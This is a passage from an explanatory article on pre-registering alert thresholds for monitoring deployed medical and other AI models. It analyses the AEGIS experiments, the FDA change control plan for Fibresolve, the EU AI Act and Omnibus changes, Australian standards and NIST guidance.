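| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 11% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0.54 |

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but the score rises with batch size because a statistical test detects small changes more easily in larger samples. A threshold of 0.30 therefore means little unless the rule also fixes the number of patients. With 100 patients per batch, AEGIS missed every batch from the second hospital because its threshold suited larger batches. A lower threshold would have separated the two hospitals well, since every batch from the second scored higher than nearly every batch from the first.

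This is the best evidence in the article that the drift score detects a real change. It doesn't show that the change was harmful, because the score is computed only from the model's inputs. In round 6, when half the batch came from the second hospital, the new model's sensitivity rose. The score also could not reach the alert threshold of 0.90 in this test, so a hospital that began receiving an entirely different group of patients might get no drift alert.

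### A tolerance that moves its own baseline

The team also tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines matched those of experts. A new version had to score at least 0.676 and beat the last approved version. The training set at first contained only scans from after treatment. As the team added scans from before surgery, the score on the golden set rose to 0.742 in round 7. It then fell to 0.723 and ended at 0.698 in round 12. AEGIS rejected all five versions after round 7.

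Afdideh and colleagues then recalculated the decisions with different tolerances. If a new version could score up to 0.018 below the last approved one, AEGIS would still reject all five, but at 0.019 it would approve them all. The version in round 8 would just pass and become the new reference, so the next version would need to be within 0.019 of a lower score, and so on down to 0.698. In total, the score would fall by 0.044, more than twice the tolerance, without any single step breaking the rule. The sepsis checks avoid this by also comparing each model with the first approved one, whose score never changes.

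The alert on the brain-tumour model was cruder. It fired if the new version did even slightly worse on the latest batch than its predecessor had on the previous batch. In round 3, it fired on a fall from 0.748 to 0.745. If nothing had changed, ordinary variation would trigger this alert about half the time.

### When the team set its thresholds

AEGIS is meant to contain thresholds that a manufacturer has fixed in advance, but the article reports no dated registration of the thresholds used in its experiments. Afdideh and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2026, nearly seven months before the journal published the final version. The preprint's date can't show that they set the thresholds before obtaining the results, because the sepsis data had been public for years.

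The team discloses one change, lowering the bottom of the drift band from 0.35 to 0.30, and reports that both values give the same decisions. With 34 features, the change matters only when exactly 11 of them have shifted. The team says it based the new value on the normal variation in rounds 0 to 5, but the drift score was exactly zero in all of them, so those rounds gave no reason to prefer 0.30 to 0.35.

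### A study that could measure harm

Neither paper measures whether pre-registration reduced harm. Wu had no alerts to act on and no similar system to compare with. AEGIS ran on stored records, so its decisions affected no patients. Afdideh and colleagues also didn't compare fixed thresholds with ones that staff could change.

An easy first step would be to study old alert rules. Many organisations keep their rules in version control, so researchers could find each time staff loosened one, run the old version on the stored readings, and list the alerts that the change removed. They could then check whether the system had really got worse. From this they could estimate how often staff relax a rule just before it would correctly fire, which the hospital in the clinic example had to guess, but they couldn't tell whether registration would have stopped them.

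Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether registering an alert rule changes results. Suppose 180 clinics use the same model to sort messages, and each writes down an alert rule with a threshold it chooses. Half register their rules with an outside board that publishes every change, while the other half keep theirs private and may change them freely. Because both groups have written rules, any difference in results would come from registration.

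The trial would need its own measure of errors, because the clinics might count their own errors leniently. Nurses who don't know which group a clinic belongs to could label a random sample of its messages every day. The researchers should also record the threshold each clinic chooses, because a clinic that expects outsiders to hold it to its rule may choose a looser threshold, which would be a drawback of registration.

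Serious faults may be too rare to wait for, so the researchers could plant some. They could add enough wrongly sorted messages from invented patients to double the error rate, on a date that staff don't know. The main outcome would be whether nurses start reading every message within 30 days of that date. If nurses did so at half of the unregistered clinics and 70% of the registered ones, the trial would need about 90 clinics in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The planted messages wouldn't cause any real patient's message to be misplaced, but they would take up nurses' time, so the researchers would have to end each exercise promptly.

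This would still measure how clinics respond rather than how many patients are harmed. If 10% of clinics had a serious injury from a missed message each year without registration, and 5% did with it, a year-long trial would need about 430 clinics in each group by the same calculation.

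## What laws and standards require to be fixed in advance

Official texts on AI monitoring include both binding law and voluntary guidance. Most call for a plan but let the organisation decide what goes in it. A plan to "monitor the error rate" would satisfy many of them whether the organisation set its alert threshold at 4% or 40%.

### Changing a medical device under a plan

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is slow for software that could improve several times a year. With a predetermined change control plan, the company and the FDA agree on certain changes when the FDA first authorises the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan.

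The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Fibresolve, for example, is software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on version 2, which adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA, co-wrote the paper.

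The plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints that IMVARIA had specified for version 1. It also limited how much worse version 2 could perform than version 1. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Test | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Significantly above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Significantly above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
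| Change in sensitivity | No worse than −10 points | – | +3.6 (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | No worse than −10 points | – | +1.4 (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although it classified only six more patients correctly than version 1 (228 instead of 222). The original endpoint required a sensitivity significantly above 30%. At the usual 5% level, that means identifying at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease. Version 1 had identified 34, so version 2 could identify at most one fewer and still meet the endpoint. The ten-point margin alone would have allowed a larger drop.

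IMVARIA put the margin in its protocol before it tested version 2. The FDA can check this because it holds the authorised plan, but readers of the article have to trust the company.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same patients makes the test weaker than a new, independent validation. IMVARIA trained version 2 on other patients, but if it tested many more versions on these 300, it could end up keeping one that happened to suit them. The article also describes the comparison in two ways, as one with the "originally authorized version" and as one with the "prior version". These are the same for version 2 but would differ for version 3, and comparing only with the prior version would allow the same gradual decline as a loose tolerance in AEGIS.

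### Why a change control plan is not an alert rule

Under a change control plan, a company tests a new version of a model on stored cases before releasing it. An alert rule repeatedly tests the version already in use on whatever cases arrive, and a model that passed the stored test can still do badly on those.

Both versions of Fibresolve identified only 11.8% of the diseased patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the predicted value. If a hospital began to see mostly early cases like these, the program would miss far more diseased patients, yet it would still pass the change control test on the 300 stored patients. Version 2 also reverts to version 1 when it lacks a patient's lung capacity, as it did for 29 of the 300. If a hospital's software stopped passing on that measurement, version 1 would be used for every patient. Detecting this would require an alert on the share of scans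 with missing data, because the change control test would still pass.

The plan also permits changes to the model but not to the test. IMVARIA may add a new input if the plan allows it, but it would have to return to the FDA to change the margin from 10 points to 15. The clinic's revision clause instead lets staff move the threshold between 6 and 8 errors while the model stays the same. A clinic whose supplier updates the model under an FDA plan would still need its own clause, because each new release invalidates the alert rule's baseline.

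### The monitoring plan in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used for recruitment or credit scoring. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. If the clinic were in the EU and had bought its message-sorting model, the seller would be the provider and the clinic would be the deployer.

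Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the Annex IV technical documentation, which the provider must draw up before the system goes on sale, and so before there are any live data. But neither Article 72 nor Annex IV requires the plan to include an alert threshold or a persistence window, or to name anyone who may change them. The clinic, as deployer, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so it would depend on the provider for any threshold or window.

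Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. These duties resemble pre-specification, but they cover a test with an end date rather than a measurement that continues for years.

EU law on medical devices goes further. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Medical Device Regulation applies alongside the AI Act and covers surveillance after a device goes on sale. Annex III of the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer's surveillance plan to contain "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. The plan must also specify how the manufacturer will detect a significant increase in incidents, and over what period.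 If the clinic's model counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must therefore already put some thresholds in writing. However, the manufacturer chooses the values and can revise them, and the thresholds may concern complaints or injuries instead of sorting errors.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The original *Article 72* required the European Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template listing the elements to include in the monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to impose one. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations.

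The original article did not require alert thresholds, but a binding list of elements could have included them. The change removed that opportunity to make thresholds compulsory.

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
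| Regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when Article 72 itself takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists it as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. The new timetable postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include Article 6, which defines the high-risk systems that Article 72 covers, so it is hard to see which systems would need a plan until Article 6 applies. The date for the voluntary template, three months before the first of the new deadlines, also suggests that legislators expected providers to need their plans later.

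Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model, the exemption covers later units of the same type. If a private clinic starts using such a model in March 2027, the seller might therefore not need a monitoring plan under the Act for years, though medical device law could still require one.

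### Planned changes and logs in the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the Act resembles the FDA's scheme. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must normally reassess whether the system complies with the Act. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider need not reassess it for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

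The rules differ mainly in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews a change control plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, an independent assessor checks most medical devices above the lowest risk class, but providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. A provider of recruitment software could therefore record its planned changes in a file that no outsider reads unless an authority asks for it. A list published on IPEX, the EU parliaments' document exchange, shows that guidelines on substantial modification and post-market monitoring are in preparation. These may clarify what providers are expected to include.

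The Act's logging duties would only partly help an auditor replay alerts. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, including events that help the provider monitor it after release. Khan and Saeed interpret this for medical AI as a record of model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. Their list omits the version of the alert rule in force. It covers what the system does, so it would probably also leave out the nurses' labels, which are needed to count the clinic's errors.

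Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. An auditor who tried in October 2027 to replay alerts from March might find that the clinic had lawfully deleted the logs. A registered rule should therefore set its own retention period, long enough for the audit it is meant to support.

### Australia's technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard*, published in July 2025, covers Australian government agencies. It divides its criteria into "required" ones, which an agency must satisfy to meet the standard, and "recommended" ones.

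The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor performance and drift "as per pre-defined metrics". They must also monitor the system as its operating procedures specify, and make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. *Statement 37*, which covers alert levels, thresholds and recipients, is only a recommendation. An agency therefore has to choose its drift metric in advance, but can arguably meet the standard without setting a threshold value for it. Operators need some trigger to know when to intervene, but it could be as loose as "when performance is clearly poor".

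IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying the standard, so the standard does not bind them as the AI Act binds providers. Regulators, auditors and ethics officers may review how far an agency has implemented the standard, but they can work inside that agency. The standard leaves incident and change management to other frameworks, so an agency would have to look there for rules on who may alter a threshold.

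The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, added in June 2026, covers AI agents, which take actions with some independence. It makes continuous monitoring a "must". Its examples include alerts for high processor use, heavy use of tokens (the units of text a model handles) and slow responses, but it gives no values for any of them. Omitting shared values is reasonable, since a normal load for one agent might indicate a serious fault in another, but the addendum could have required each agency to write down its own.

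### What NIST recommends and what remains unsettled

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It recommends monitoring plans for deployed systems, clearly defined roles, and regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also recommends that organisations document how much risk they will tolerate, but does not prescribe a level. The clinic could follow the framework with an alert threshold of 4% or 10%, provided it could explain the choice.

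NIST's report of March 2026 sets no requirements either. It lists baselines and thresholds as a gap, and several of the other problems that Rao and colleagues collected from workshops and papers help to explain why nobody has filled it:

- *What to measure.* Participants found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and a threshold has no meaning until somebody has chosen the metric.
- *How far a number carries over.* Organisations calculate metrics differently for each use, so a threshold that suits one system may be useless for another.
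- *How often to check.* One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. The length of a persistence window counted in readings depends on the answer.
- *How uncertain the measurement is.* One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. An organisation that ignores it cannot work out how many false alerts its threshold will cause.
- *When to test again.* The report cites a paper that asks which criteria should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations should stop.

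Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and how anyone can trust a company's checks on its own compliance. A dated rule held by an outsider would partly answer the question about trust, but the report does not discuss pre-registration as a remedy.

Rao and colleagues also refer to continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in M-25-21, a separate memorandum from the White House budget office. Their own report is meant to guide research.

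### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Monitoring plan | Numerical thresholds | Named approver | Dated record | Outside review | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Covers changes to the model; not a plan for live alerts | Yes, as pass marks for each change | The FDA approves the plan | Yes, in the FDA's file | Yes, before the device goes on sale | Optional to request; binding once authorised |
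| EU AI Act | Yes | For tests before release; none required for live alerts | No | Signed and dated test reports; no dated history of alert rules | For most medical devices; not for most Annex III systems | Yes, mainly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Yes, but the manufacturer chooses them | No | Thresholds are in the technical documentation | For most devices above the lowest risk class | Yes, already |
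| Australian technical standard | Required, through operating procedures | Recommended; only the metrics are required | Not in its monitoring statements | Not in its monitoring statements | Possible, by internal or external bodies | Agencies are encouraged to apply it |
| NIST framework (2023) | Recommended | No; organisations set their own risk tolerance | Recommends clear roles | Recommends documentation | Recommends independent assessors or internal experts | No |
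| NIST report (2026) | No | No; lists them as a gap | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table means only that the instrument does not require the item. An organisation may have to provide it under another rule, such as a quality-management standard that requires signatures on controlled documents. Industry standards can also go further on a single point. UL 4600, for example, includes a threshold in its definition of a safety performance indicator.

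### A plan or a pre-registration

None of these texts requires an organisation to pre-register its alert rules. They require some elements of pre-registration for some purposes, but never all of them for a live alert.

The FDA's plan comes closest to pre-registration. It contains numerical pass marks, an outsider holds a dated copy, and the company cannot relax the marks on its own. However, the plan applies only when a new version replaces an old one. Full pre-registration would also require the FDA to impose these conditions on the thresholds that a manufacturer applies to a device in use.

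The EU AI Act requires a provider to write its monitoring plan before release but lets it leave out the thresholds. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date, so it could add a threshold of 4% in March and replace it with 6% in May. Annex IV calls for a description of changes to the system, but does not clearly require one for changes to the plan. An authority that asked for the file in August might therefore see only the 6% threshold.

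There is a good argument against fixing numbers in law. A legislator can't know the right error rate for every clinic, and any figure would soon be out of date. But a law can require organisations to choose their own numbers, as EU medical device law already does, and to file them with somebody before the data arrive. This would add little work for an organisation that already has an alert rule. It would add more for one that has never chosen a threshold, but that organisation would also gain the most from having to choose one.

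The European Commission could encourage this without new legislation. Its voluntary template for monitoring plans could include fields for the threshold, the persistence window, the approver and each version's effective date, along with a request that providers keep old versions. Providers could leave these fields blank, but the threshold field would at least make them aware if they had not chosen a threshold.
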